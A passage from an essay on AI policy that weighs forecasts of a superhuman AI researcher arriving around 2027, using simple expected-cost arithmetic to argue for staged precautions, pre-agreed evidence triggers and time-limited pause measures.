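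Test scores will be less helpful, because fewer and fewer test questions are hard for the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

The policy that a strategy document recommends needs separate evidence from its forecast. METR's data cannot show whether companies would keep to a pause, whether China would join an agreement, or whether safety researchers would use the time well. A reader could accept every number in the update and still prefer another policy. Someone who thinks superhuman AI researchers are ten years away could still want to start negotiating an agreement now, because they expect the negotiations to take that long.

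### Does checking favour delay?

Checking takes time, and there may be little of it if the team is right. If a reader thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 40 per cent chance of arriving during 2027, spread evenly over the year, then waiting three months that year for better evidence carries about a 10 per cent risk of being too late. METR's investigation took almost three months. Advocates are right that waiting is also a decision, and that it is sometimes worse than acting.

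But many precautions are worth taking at any probability within the disputed range. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would reduce that loss by a tenth. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent, so readers who put the chance at 15 per cent and readers who put it at 45 per cent should both support it, and they can act while they continue to argue. A drastic measure that costs 20 units and halves the loss is worth taking only above 40 per cent. The two groups should disagree about that measure, so more checking could change the decision.

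Governments can also approve a response in stages, as Roosevelt did with the atomic bomb in 1941. He was committing only to the next step, so he did not have to be certain that a bomb would work. The equivalent for AI would be to start now on whatever takes longest and is easiest to abandon. Companies could protect their models better against theft, engineers could work on ways to verify a pause, and legislatures could create a power to order one without using it yet. Congress could also demand the unredacted report, as Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

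It helps to agree beforehand on what evidence would trigger the next stage. For example, a government might decide that if a second outside team confirms a speed-up of 1.7 or more, companies must stop using new models for AI research until the models pass a safety review. If a company refuses to allow the assessment by the agreed date, the restriction should apply anyway, so that nobody gains by withholding evidence. The restriction should lapse after a fixed period unless the government renews it, in case the warning was wrong.

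Some threats develop too quickly for a staged response. If a superhuman AI researcher could arrive within weeks and its effects would be irreversible, a government might have to order a costly pause on a probability of 20 per cent. A reader can openly lower the threshold for acting in such cases without overstating the probability. Mowshowitz also wants plans that still work if superintelligence arrives after 2027. A government that uses up its political support by treating a single year as an emergency may have none left in 2029.
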